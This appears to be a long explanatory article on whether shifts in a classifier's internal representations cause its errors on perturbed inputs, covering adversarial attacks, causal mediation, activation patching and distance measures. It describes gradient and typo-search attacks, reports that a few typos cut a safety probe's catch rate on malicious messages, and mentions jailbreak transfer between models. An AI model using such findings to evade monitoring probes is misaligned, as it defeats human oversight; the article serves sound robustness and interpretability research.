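# Do shifts in a classifier's internal representations cause its errors on perturbed inputs, and how can such claims be tested?

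## Perturbed inputs, embeddings and classifier errors

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "digital clock" or "dolphin" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most classifiers of images and text are neural networks, which compute the label through many layers of intermediate results. A small change to the input, such as a misspelled word or a faint pattern of noise over a picture, can make the network give the wrong label where a person would still give the right one. The change also alters the intermediate results, which are the network's internal representation of the input, and researchers often explain the wrong label by the altered representation. That explanation may well be right in many cases, but the usual evidence for it is that the representation moved and the label was wrong, which would look much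 the same if the altered representation had not caused the error.

### Encoder and readout

A classifier can be divided into an encoder and a readout. The encoder, which is nearly all of the network, turns the input into a list of numbers called the embedding. The readout, often a single linear layer, turns the embedding into one score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the label, and a standard function called the softmax can convert the logits into probabilities. Every layer computes a representation, and the embedding is the representation that the readout takes as its input.

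ResNet-50, a widely used image network, receives a photograph of a digital clock as a grid of pixel values. Each layer computes feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly some visual pattern appears at each place in the picture. At the end, the network averages each map over the whole picture, and the resulting 2,048 numbers are the embedding. For each of 1,000 classes, the readout multiplies those numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results, and "digital clock" gets the highest total. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) changed each pixel by no more than 16 steps on a scale of 256, and the network labelled the altered picture "space heater".

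Text classifiers process sentences in a similar way. A classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, first splits a sentence into subwords, the common words and word fragments in its fixed vocabulary. The encoder computes a vector for each subword that also depends on the subwords around it. The classifier then combines these vectors into one embedding, for instance by averaging them, and a linear readout produces two logits, one for positive and one for negative. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) give the example of a line from a film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", whose label changes from positive to negative when "beautiful" is misspelled as "beuatiful". Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Clean Accuracy* that a typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar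 subwords, so that the encoder starts from fragments instead of the whole word.

Tang and colleagues also measured how useful BERT's encoder is before it is trained for the task. When they froze the encoder and trained only a linear readout, accuracy was 86.1% on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. Training the encoder and readout together raised it to 92.3%. Some readouts have no trained weights of their own. CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space, labels an image by choosing the class whose short description has the embedding closest to the image's.

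### Noise, corruption and attack

Here, a perturbation is a change to the input that leaves the correct label the same. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) state this as an assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. It needs stating because adding even one word can change the correct label. If "The movie was good" becomes "The movie was not good", a classifier that keeps its old label is now wrong. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) inserted such negations, and a sentiment classifier changed its label only 28.5% of the time. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, likewise defends an account in which an altered input is an adversarial example because its new label is wrong, not merely because it differs from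 the old one.

Perturbations have different sources. Random noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel. Ordinary corruption, such as blur, bad lighting or typos, occurs when people take photos or type. In an adversarial attack, someone searches for a change that will make a particular classifier err.

For images the search usually follows the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes, for every pixel, whether making it a little brighter or darker would raise the classifier's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer), and moves all the pixels a small step in the harmful direction. It then pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the permitted limit back to that limit, and repeats. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, lightly adapted, one step is

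xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL) ),

where L is the loss, α the step size and Π the pulling back. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Letters do not come in small steps, so Pruthi and colleagues simply tried every permitted edit (swapping, dropping, adding or mistyping one letter inside a longer word) until one of them flipped the label.

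Typos chosen to cause errors do much more damage than random ones. Under random typos, Karanam and Bhargav's classifier kept its label on 98.5% of about 200 reviews. One chosen edit per sentence lowered the accuracy of Pruthi and colleagues' BERT classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%, which is below chance. Newer models show the same gap. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), ordinary typing errors lowered one text classifier's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, while a search for the most damaging typos changed another classifier's decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese sentences with a single typo and on 77.5% with three. Random typos also change decisions when there are enough of them. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), typos in 20% of the characters changed between 6.0% of decisions, for a larger model, and 16.0%, for a small one.

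Ford and colleagues explain the gap geometrically. For a linear classifier, the boundary between right and wrong labels is a flat plane. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of an image's 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) moves the image by about 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54, but nearly all of that movement is parallel to the plane and brings the image no closer to it. If the classifier errs on 1% of such noisy copies, the plane must be about 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the original image, because a normally distributed quantity exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. An attacker who moves the image directly towards the plane therefore needs a change more than twenty times shorter than the noise. Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but in the several networks that Ford and colleagues measured, most test images lay close to the linear prediction.

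### Representation shift and margin

The same geometry returns inside the network. Write x for the clean input, x′ for the perturbed one, and h(x) and h(x′) for their representations at some layer. The representation shift is the difference

Δ = h(x′) − h(x).

The shift in a classifier's internal representation of an input is a vector with a direction and a length, and its size can be measured as a single number in several ways.

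Now let h be the embedding and let the readout be linear, so that class k has the logit zₖ(x) = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ, with a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ. If t is the correct class, the margin is

m(x) = zₜ(x) − max zₖ(x), the maximum running over all classes k other than t.

The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. A perturbation causes an error when m(x) > 0 and m(x′) < 0. Definitions vary slightly between papers. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) measures the margin from the answer the model scores highest, whether or not it is correct, so this margin cannot be negative.

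A toy example shows that a larger shift in the embedding can change the margin less than a smaller one. Suppose a sentiment classifier has an embedding of two numbers. Its positive logit equals the first number, its negative logit equals minus the first number, and the second number affects neither. A positive review with the embedding (1, 0) gets logits of 1 and −1, a margin of 2. One typo moves the embedding to (1, 5), a shift of length 5, and the margin is still 2. Another typo moves the original embedding to (−0.5, 0), a shift of length 1.5. The logits become −0.5 and 0.5, so the margin is −1 and the classifier wrongly labels the review negative.

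In general, as long as the same class j remains the strongest rival, the margin changes by

m(x′) − m(x) = (wₜ − wⱼ) · Δ.

Only the part of the shift along wₜ − wⱼ changes the gap between the scores of classes t and j. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) likewise notes that, for a single class, the effect of a feature change on an inner-product readout depends on the change's length times the cosine of its angle to the class weights. Even a long shift therefore leaves the score unchanged if it is at right angles to those weights.

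### From the shift to the error

Perturbed inputs shift a classifier's internal representations and also produce errors, and many papers attribute the errors to the shift. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, compared attacked images with images carrying random noise and tracked the relative size of the shift through the layers of Inception v3, an image classifier. The adversarial shift grew through the layers and was far larger than the random one at the top of the network. They conclude that the network amplifies the perturbation and that this leads to a wrong prediction. Xie and colleagues found activity in the feature maps of attacked images at places where the picture shows nothing relevant. They write that this activity can overwhelm the true signal and lead the network to err, but concede that this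 "noise" was hard to quantify. For CLIP, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, describe attacked images as displaced into fragile regions, away from where clean images lie.

A model's internal representation often moves without an error. Wani and colleagues perturbed images given to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Writing a false or arbitrary answer across the picture moved the representation a long way, in their smallest model nearly as far as the distance to an unrelated picture. Yet about four in five of these overlays left that model's answer unchanged. Sliding the picture sideways turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. The overlays moved the representation most and changed the most answers, 19.2%, as the usual explanation would predict, but random strings in the same boxes changed only 6.4% and empty boxes 4.3%.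 Wani and colleagues conclude that the model was treating the text as an instruction, which a measure of how far the representation moved does not capture.

Much work, including on detectors, relies on the inference from shift to error. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes and flags distant inputs. According to *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), this method exploits the tendency of attacks to push inputs away from natural data. A deployed detector has only x′, not the clean x, so it cannot compute Δ and needs a proxy. Malik and colleagues add strong random noise to the incoming image and switch on a defence if its embedding moves far. Averaged over clean and attacked images from eight datasets, this raised the accuracy of one existing defence from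 65.7% to 71.4%. With weak noise the difference reverses, and the embeddings of attacked images move slightly less than those of clean ones.

Repairs rely more heavily on the inference that shifts in representations cause errors. Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser to clean up images before the classifier receives them. A version trained to restore the pixels removed more than half of the pixel noise from the most heavily attacked images, but accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 14.4% with no defence. A version trained to restore the classifier's logits reached 69.2%. The attacks were designed against the classifier alone, without the denoiser. Xie and colleagues put denoising steps inside the network and trained it on attacked images. The denoising steps raised accuracy from 52.5%, with that training alone, to 55.7%.

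Some developers of language models monitor for malicious requests with a probe, a small linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that one ordinary typo rotates the activations at the mistyped word by 43 to 56 degrees. A probe that caught 97.4% of malicious messages at a 1% false-alarm rate caught 85.4% when the messages had about three typos each. The language model itself still mostly interpreted the requests correctly, and the intent of the message survived the typos in 94.6% of the pairs that David and colleagues checked. The size of the rotation therefore cannot by itself explain why the typos impaired the probe much more than the model.

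A shift in a classifier's embedding can predict errors without causing them, just as a falling barometer needle predicts a storm without causing it. Low air pressure causes both, so holding the needle up would not prevent the storm. Freiesleben, summarising the philosopher David Lewis, says that one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. For a classifier, this means testing whether the label would have been right if a stated feature of the shift had been absent and the rest of the computation had been left alone. The feature has to be stated because the readout receives only the embedding, so any effect of the perturbation on the label must pass through the embedding as a whole.

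A detector can use shifts in a classifier's internal representations to flag errors even if the shifts don't cause them, but in that case a repair that only reversed the shifts would not correct the errors. Liao and colleagues' denoiser does improve the labels, but it works by changing the image, which affects both the representations and the labels. The fact that they change together therefore doesn't show whether one causes the other.

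## Stating the claim so that it can be wrong

In its broadest form, the claim that shifts in the embedding cause a classifier's errors on perturbed inputs cannot be false. In a feedforward classifier, a typo can affect the label only by changing the embedding, so every error it causes involves a shift there. Replacing the whole perturbed embedding with the clean one therefore always restores the clean label. An investigator would learn nothing about the classifier from this test, because the result would be the same for any weights, including random ones.

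Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias in the language model GPT-2. They changed one word of a sentence, for instance "nurse" to "man", and asked which parts of the network carried the effect to the model's choice between "he" and "she". Setting all the neurons at that word to the values they take under the new word has exactly the same effect as changing the word, which the paper notes is true "by definition". This is not true of attention heads, the components that move information between word positions, because information can also travel around them. In all but the smallest model, more of the effect went through the heads than around them. That result could have been different, so it is evidence about how GPT-2 works.

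The argument applies to any complete cross-section of a network, not just the last one. It doesn't apply to a single block with a skip connection, because the connection carries the block's perturbed input around it, and that signal remains even when the block's output is restored. A claim that can be wrong therefore has to be about some part or feature of the shift.

### Four kinds of claim

Such claims usually concern the size of the shift, its direction, its location in the network or the process that produces it. Liao and colleagues describe a process in which the perturbation grows from layer to layer, while Xie and colleagues focus on location, with activity appearing where the picture shows nothing relevant. *Rethinking Feature Perturbation for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (2026) also considers how much the relational structure of a representation changes and whether the shift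 leaves the main subspace of clean features. It presents its descriptors as a way to examine shifts rather than a complete account of their geometry.

A size claim holds that larger shifts cause more errors. It predicts that lengthening a shift without changing its direction raises the error rate, and in its strict form that shifts of equal length do equal damage. Two papers give evidence against the strict form. *Beyond Perturbation Magnitude* (2026) compared how far perturbations moved the representations of multimodal models with how much a quantity computed from those representations changed. Larger movements went with larger changes overall, but among movements of similar size, the larger one produced the larger change only 50 to 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This is partly because the sizes being compared hardly differed, but the changes still differed, and size could not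 account for that. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) searched for pairs of shifts from the same starting point whose lengths differed by at most 10%, but where one changed the model's output probabilities at least twice as much as the other. It found such pairs across architectures, layers and modalities. They refute the strict form but do not show that size is irrelevant, and *Fisher-IRG* does not argue that it is.

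A direction claim is that movement along certain axes causes the errors. If so, removing the part of the shift along those axes should correct the classifier's labels, while an equally large change along other axes should not.

A location claim names a layer, a channel or a token position, and predicts that restoring the clean activations there corrects the label, while restoring as many activations elsewhere does not. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units that researchers choose: whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, groups of neurons, and directions that mix many neurons. An investigator can test neurons one by one, but n neurons form 2ⁿ groups, which is usually too many to test exhaustively. Finding a mixed direction takes an extra tool, such as a trained classifier, whose errors then affect the result. Some location claims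 hold up well. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues needed to intervene on only 10 of the 144 attention heads to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

A process claim says how the shift comes about, for example through amplification from layer to layer. It predicts that limiting the growth in the middle of the network prevents the error even if the early shift stays the same. Such a claim needs to specify the layers involved. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes to a representation's angle with changes to its magnitude, matched at a length of 5. The intervention began at layer 8 and ended at layer 15. By the final layer, the angular changes had grown to a length of 123.8 and the magnitude changes to 38.9. Most of this relative gap was already present at layer 15, where the lengths were 35.9 and 12.7.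 After that, they grew by similar factors, about 3.4 and 3.1. The accuracy of a claim that "the later layers" amplify angular changes more therefore depends heavily on which layers it means. A process claim also has to connect the growth to the margin, because growth in length is not itself an error.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis splits an effect by the route it takes. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug's total effect is the change in recovery when patients take the drug and whatever aspirin it leads them to take. Its natural direct effect is the change when they take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Its natural indirect effect is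 the change when they don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

In a classifier, the perturbation corresponds to the drug, the margin to recovery, and some internal variable Z, such as one channel, to the aspirin. Z is the mediator, the variable through which the cause acts. Write M(x, z) for the margin when the network receives the input x while the investigator holds Z at the value z. For a clean input x and its perturbed version x′,

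total effect = M(x′, Z(x′)) − M(x, Z(x)),

natural direct effect = M(x′, Z(x)) − M(x, Z(x)),

natural indirect effect = M(x, Z(x′)) − M(x, Z(x)).

Two of these margins, M(x′, Z(x)) and M(x, Z(x′)), come from mixed runs that investigators create by activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. A corrupting patch puts the perturbed value of Z into the clean run, and the resulting change in margin is the indirect effect. A restoring patch puts the clean value of Z into the perturbed run, and the remaining change from the clean margin is the direct effect.

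Pearl devotes much of his paper to the assumptions needed to estimate these quantities, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Vig and colleagues point out that networks don't have this problem, because an investigator can run the same sentence under any setting. In one of their examples, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", compared with 31.5% and 2.4% after "The man said that". The ratio of "he" to "she" rose from about 0.14 to 13.1, and the relative increase, 92.6, is the total effect. Mediation analysis then measures how much of this effect appears when the sentence still contains "nurse" and only some of the neurons take their "man" values. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops a general theory of when a simple causal model describes a network, treats this kind of analysis as the special case of a three-variable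 chain.

The value at which the investigator holds Z is part of the claim. Mueller and colleagues list several common choices, including zero, the mean over many inputs and the value from another input. In an example from Pearl, a drug works only with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, but it does have one if aspirin is held at a normal dose. Similarly, zeroing a channel and returning it to its clean value are different experiments that can give different results.

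### Necessity and sufficiency

Under Lewis's test, an effect causally depends on a cause if the effect would have happened with the cause and would not have happened without it. Freiesleben's summary gave only the second condition, but Mueller and colleagues quote both. Testing the two conditions for a feature of a representation shift requires different patches. The feature is necessary for an error if removing only that feature from the perturbed run corrects the label. It is sufficient if adding only that feature to the clean run makes the classifier err.

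The answers can disagree. Suppose a perturbation switches two channels, a and b, from 0 to 1 in some middle layer, and the margin falls from 1 to −1. In one network the error needs both channels; in another, either is enough. Taking a as the mediator gives these margins and effects:

| | Error needs both channels | Either channel is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run, a set to 1 | 1 | −1 |
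| Perturbed run, a set back to 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Perturbed run | −1 | −1 |
| Total effect | −2 | −2 |
| Indirect effect through a | 0 | −2 |
| Direct effect | 0 | −2 |

When the error needs both channels, a is necessary but not sufficient, and using only corrupting patches would suggest that it has no effect. When either channel is enough to cause the error, a is sufficient but not necessary, and restoring patches alone would miss its effect. The direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total effect in either network. Pearl proves that the total effect instead equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from perturbed back to clean. In a linear system, reversing the change gives an equal and opposite indirect effect, so the direct and indirect effects do add up to the total and both patches give the same number.

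The effects of individual neurons in real networks can be far from additive. When Vig and colleagues changed the neurons of GPT-2 small one at a time, the indirect effects summed to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together gave an effect of 112.3. Testing neurons only one at a time would therefore have put the effect at less than a twentieth of its size. Changing about 4% of the neurons together was enough to match the full effect.

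### What a mechanism claim requires

Interventionist philosophers of science, of whom James Woodward is the best known, explain causation by what would happen under an ideal manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the conditions that he and Christopher Hitchcock set for such a manipulation. First, it alone must fix the value of the supposed cause. Second, it may influence the effect only through the supposed cause. It also must not result from anything that influences the effect by another route, and it must leave the effect's other causes unchanged. A drug trial breaks the second condition if patients recover because taking a pill encourages them. Liao and colleagues' denoiser also breaks it when used to test a single feature, because the denoiser changes the image itself. Patches do better, but a patch that restores a whole layer doesn't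 test one direction within that layer.

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, ask what would establish that something is a working part of a mechanism. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. Suppose that disabling a certain neuron stops the worm from backing away, that stimulating the neuron makes it back away without a touch, and that the neuron fires when a touch makes the worm retreat. Together these results are enough, provided the activity matches in kind and strength across the experiments. Stimulating the neuron violently can kill it, but brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot, so the violent experiment doesn't help explain the effects of brushing. Similarly, if typos move a classifier's embedding only 2 units along some axis, an experiment that causes errors by pushing it 50 units that way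 doesn't help explain the errors that typos cause.

Craver and colleagues offer this test as sufficient but not necessary. Removing one of a person's kidneys may have no measurable effect because the other takes over, even though the removed kidney had been working. The same is true of channel a in the network where either channel is enough.

### A long shift and a short one

Suppose an embedding has 100 dimensions and a clean input has a margin of 2. Let w, a vector of length 1, be the correct class's weights minus those of its only rival, so that a shift Δ changes the margin by w · Δ. Suppose a random perturbation shifts the embedding by a length of 10, with every direction equally likely. The squares of the shift's 100 components add up to 100, so the squared component along w averages 1. That component is therefore approximately normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation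 1. The label flips when it falls below −2, which happens in about 2.3% of cases. A shift of length 2.1 pointing straight against w is only about a fifth as long, but it takes the margin to −0.1 and flips the label every time.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the general version. For a linear classifier in d dimensions, a change in a random direction must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest change that flips the label, which here means about 20 instead of 2. They extend the result to boundaries with small curvature. They also show that an attacker who can search only a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest, however large d is.

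In the example, larger random shifts cause more errors. Random shifts of length 20 flip about 16% of labels, and those of length 40 flip about 31%. The share never exceeds half, because a random shift is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it. A test using only random noise would correctly confirm the size claim for those inputs, but a test that mixed random shifts of length 10 with attacks of length 2.1 would show that the shorter shifts cause far more errors.

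Only some interventions can separate the explanations. Suppose a random shift of length 10 has a component of −2.2 along w and flips the label. Restoring that component alone returns the margin to 2 and corrects the label, even though the rest of the shift, about 9.8 long, stays in place. Halving the entire shift also corrects the label, because it halves the harmful component too and leaves a margin of 0.9. So correcting an error by shrinking the whole shift is not evidence that the shift's size caused the error. A more informative test is to delete everything except the component along w, which shrinks the shift from 10 to 2.2 but leaves the error in place.

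The claim that movement along w causes the errors is almost as empty as the broad claim about the whole embedding, because with a linear readout w is by definition the direction that changes the margin. To make a claim that could be wrong, the investigator has to choose the direction in some other way, such as taking the average shift that typos produce in a separate set of reviews, or choose a direction in an earlier layer, where the rest of the network might still cancel the movement.

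### A template for a testable claim

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) expresses a causal claim about a network as an average score that must reach a threshold. The average is taken over a stated population of inputs and a stated population of interventions, and changing either population changes the claim. In one experiment, he cut a layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256 and checked whether the reduced network still gave the same answers as the original when he swapped activations between two images in both networks. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Whether it is true that the reduced network behaves like the original therefore depends on the swap probability, which a careless author might not report. Asiaee says that his method makes the estimate of the score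 reliable but does not show that the score captures the right mechanism.

The number of trials belongs in the plan as well. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, 738 independent trials, fixed in advance, put an average score between 0 and 1 within 5 percentage points of its true value with 95% confidence. A claim about a sentiment classifier and misspelled reviews might then read as follows, with invented figures:

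- Variable: the component of the embedding along v, the average shift that typos cause in a separate set of reviews.
- Intervention: in the perturbed run, return that component to its clean value and leave the rest of the embedding alone. As a control, move the embedding equally far in a random direction. The control matters because an attack that stops at the first wrong label leaves many inputs just past the boundary, where almost any push might correct them.
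- Population of inputs: 738 reviews, drawn at random from those that the classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly after one chosen typo, none of them used to find v.
- Predicted effect size: the intervention corrects at least 60% of the errors, and the control at most 20%.
- Refuting result: the intervention corrects fewer than 55%, or the control more than 25%.

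## Measuring how far a representation moves

A claim about a representation shift usually includes a number, for example that a typo moves the embedding 2 units along some axis. That number depends on the measure, the layer and what the investigator compares it with. Some measures compare the clean and perturbed versions of one input. Others compare a whole set of clean inputs with the set of perturbed versions, and can miss a shift that makes every predicted label wrong.

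### Measures for a single input

In the table, t is the correct class and j is the highest-scoring incorrect class. Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean representations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | ‖Δ‖ | The shift's direction and the layer's usual scale |
| Relative distance | ‖Δ‖ / ‖h(x)‖ | The shift's direction |
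| Cosine distance | 1 − h(x) · h(x′) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(x′)‖) | Any change in length |
| Movement along the readout direction | (wₜ − wⱼ) · Δ / ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖ | Everything at right angles to that direction |
| Mahalanobis distance | √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ) | Which class scores the shift changes |
| Nearest-neighbour recovery | Whether x is among the k clean inputs closest to x′ | Movement too small to change the neighbours |

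Relative distance is useful for comparing layers whose activations differ in size, but it depends on where the origin is. Suppose the first coordinate of the representation is 10 for every input and the second averages zero. If a typo moves an input's representation from (10, 1) to (10, 2), the relative distance is about 0.1. The first coordinate cannot distinguish inputs because it is constant. Subtracting the average representation sets it to zero, and the same shift then has a relative distance of 1.

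Cosine distance is common for text. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare texts by averaging each text's token vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between the averages. Cosine distance ignores vector length, so the distance between an embedding and a doubled copy of it is zero. A linear readout without bias terms would give both the same label, but the margin would be twice as large for the doubled copy.

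Negative movement along the readout direction means that the embedding has moved towards the rival class, which lowers the margin. At earlier layers, an investigator can use the gradient of the margin instead, but this predicts the change in margin well only for small shifts.

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to shifts in directions where the representations of clean inputs vary less. If two independent coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a shift of 1 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.1 along the first and 10 along the second. The 2018 detector that flags inputs far from the training classes uses this distance, measured from the average of each class. An invertible estimate of the covariance matrix Σ requires more clean inputs than dimensions. With too few inputs, the distance depends on how the investigator makes the estimate invertible.

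Nearest-neighbour recovery is the share of perturbed inputs whose clean version is still among their k nearest neighbours. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) reports it for 48 small networks that classify handwritten digits, using 1,000 clean images and k = 10. One attack it tests, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. With pixel changes of 4/255, FGSM lowered the accuracy of undefended networks from 89.3% to 80.6%. But every attacked image still had its clean version among its ten nearest neighbours, and the average shift was only 7.3% of the median distance between two clean images.

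These figures were measured in the layer's 64 dimensions. Ismalej and colleagues' main results come from a three-dimensional embedding of that layer, made with a visualisation method called M-PHATE. With pixel changes of 16/255, recovery in the undefended networks was 87.4% in the layer itself and 24.7% in the embedding. A claim about what the readout does should be based on the 87.4% figure, because the readout receives the 64 numbers.

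### Measures for whole sets of inputs

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests whether two sets of representations could come from the same distribution. It uses a similarity function k(u, v), often exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = (average k between clean inputs) + (average k between perturbed inputs) − 2 × (average k between a clean and a perturbed input).

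To judge the result, the investigator pools the two sets, randomly reassigns the labels "clean" and "perturbed" many times, and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. For the FGSM attack with pixel changes of 4/255, Ismalej and colleagues found that the shuffled value was at least as large in 92% of shuffles on average, so the test gave no sign of a shift. Each attacked image had stayed near its own original, which made the two sets more alike than random halves of the pool, and the formula does not use the pairing between perturbed and clean images.

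Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does use the pairing. Put the clean representations in the rows of a matrix X and the perturbed ones, in the same order, in the rows of Y, and subtract each column's average. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then hold the inner products between every two inputs, and linear CKA is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² ),

with each sum running over all i and j. It is 1 when the two sets have the same pattern of inner products up to a scale factor. As *POUR* (2025) proves, rotating all the representations or multiplying them all by one number leaves CKA at 1.

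MMD and CKA can both miss a shift that causes errors. Suppose a sentiment classifier's embedding is a single number, 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, with equal numbers of each, and the readout uses only the sign. If a perturbation flips the sign of every embedding, every predicted label is wrong. MMD is 0 because the perturbed set contains the same values as the clean set, and CKA is 1 because all the inner products are unchanged. Euclidean distance or movement along the readout direction would detect the shift, since every embedding has moved by 2.

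MMD is still useful for a deployed system that receives new inputs without their clean versions. CKA is mainly useful for comparing layers or networks of different widths, whose representations can't be subtracted from one another. Testing a claim about why particular inputs are misclassified requires a measure that applies to single inputs.

### Layer, position and yardstick

In text classifiers, a typo often changes the number of subwords, so the fifth vectors of the clean and misspelled sentences may belong to different words. An investigator can average the subword vectors within each word before comparing words, or compare the embeddings of whole sentences. Averaging over a sentence dilutes a local shift. If a typo moves one of 20 token vectors by 10 and leaves the others unchanged, the average moves by 0.5. The relevant figure is 0.5 for a readout that takes the average as its input,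 and 10 for a claim about how later layers process the misspelled word.

Interpreting a distance also requires a baseline. Ismalej and colleagues divide the average shift by the median distance between two clean inputs. Another baseline is the shift caused by a harmless transformation, such as a slight change in a photograph's brightness that leaves the classifier's labels correct. If the harmless transformation moves the embedding as far as the attack does, the length of the shift alone cannot explain the attack's errors.

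The third yardstick is random noise of the same length as the attack's shift, and the noise's scale is easy to get wrong in high dimensions. If a representation has d = 900 coordinates and each receives independent noise with standard deviation s, the squared length of the noise is a sum of 900 squares that average s². The length is therefore about √900 × s = 30s, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7s. To match an attack that shifts the representation by 6, the noise needs a standard deviation of 6/30 = 0.2 per coordinate. A standard deviation of 6 per coordinate would give a length of about 180. Liu and colleagues avoid this conversion by rescaling a random vector to the length they want.

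Comparing the attack with input noise of equal length shows whether the network responds more strongly to the attack than to an arbitrary change. Adding noise to the representation, equal in length to the shift the attack causes there, shows whether the layers after it respond to the direction of the shift or just to its length.

Two attacks with the same nominal limit can change an image by different amounts. One of Ismalej and colleagues' attacks, which they call the ℓ∞ attack, moves only the most sensitive pixel by the full permitted amount and the others proportionally less. With a nominal limit of 32/255, FGSM changed images by an average Euclidean length of 2.63, and the ℓ∞ attack by 0.64. Networks trained against the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy when tested on that same attack, but among the trained networks their representations moved furthest on average across all attacks. Ismalej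 and colleagues say that accuracy and representation shift therefore rank the defences in opposite orders, but acknowledge that the accuracy tests differed in difficulty. When the ℓ∞-trained and FGSM-trained networks were tested on the same FGSM attack at this limit, the two rankings agreed. The ℓ∞-trained networks lost 72.1 points of accuracy, with a normalised shift of 0.300, and the FGSM-trained networks lost 32.6 points, with a shift of 0.206.

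### The same function from different representations

Even with a suitable scale for measuring it, a shift can be interpreted only together with the computation that follows. For example, one network might have a two-number embedding and readout weights (1, 0), so its score is the first number. A second network rotates every embedding by 90 degrees and uses the rotated readout weights (0, 1), so it gives the same score as the first for every input. Adding (−2, 0) to the embedding lowers the score by 2 in the first network but leaves it unchanged in the second.

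Rotating a representation preserves distances, but rescaling it does not. In many networks, each neuron applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying all the weights and constants leading into such a layer by 10, and dividing the weights leading out of it by 10, leaves the network's function unchanged but makes every distance in the layer ten times as large. Armenta (2026) uses this in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* to prove that no measure that combines raw hidden distance with output changes stays the same under such rescaling. Dividing by the distance between the representations of clean inputs cancels a factor shared by all neurons. If every neuron has its own factor, the rescaling can still change both this ratio and cosine distance. It does not change Mahalanobis distance, because Σ changes along with the representations.

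Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used the same argument to explain why some attacks transfer between models and others do not. An altered image that fools one image classifier often fools another, and text that makes one language model comply with harmful requests often works on others. But two groups had found that altered images that made one vision-language model comply with such requests mostly failed on other models. Gupta and colleagues propose that attacks on the input transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar functions, whereas attacks on internal representations transfer only if the representations happen to be aligned.

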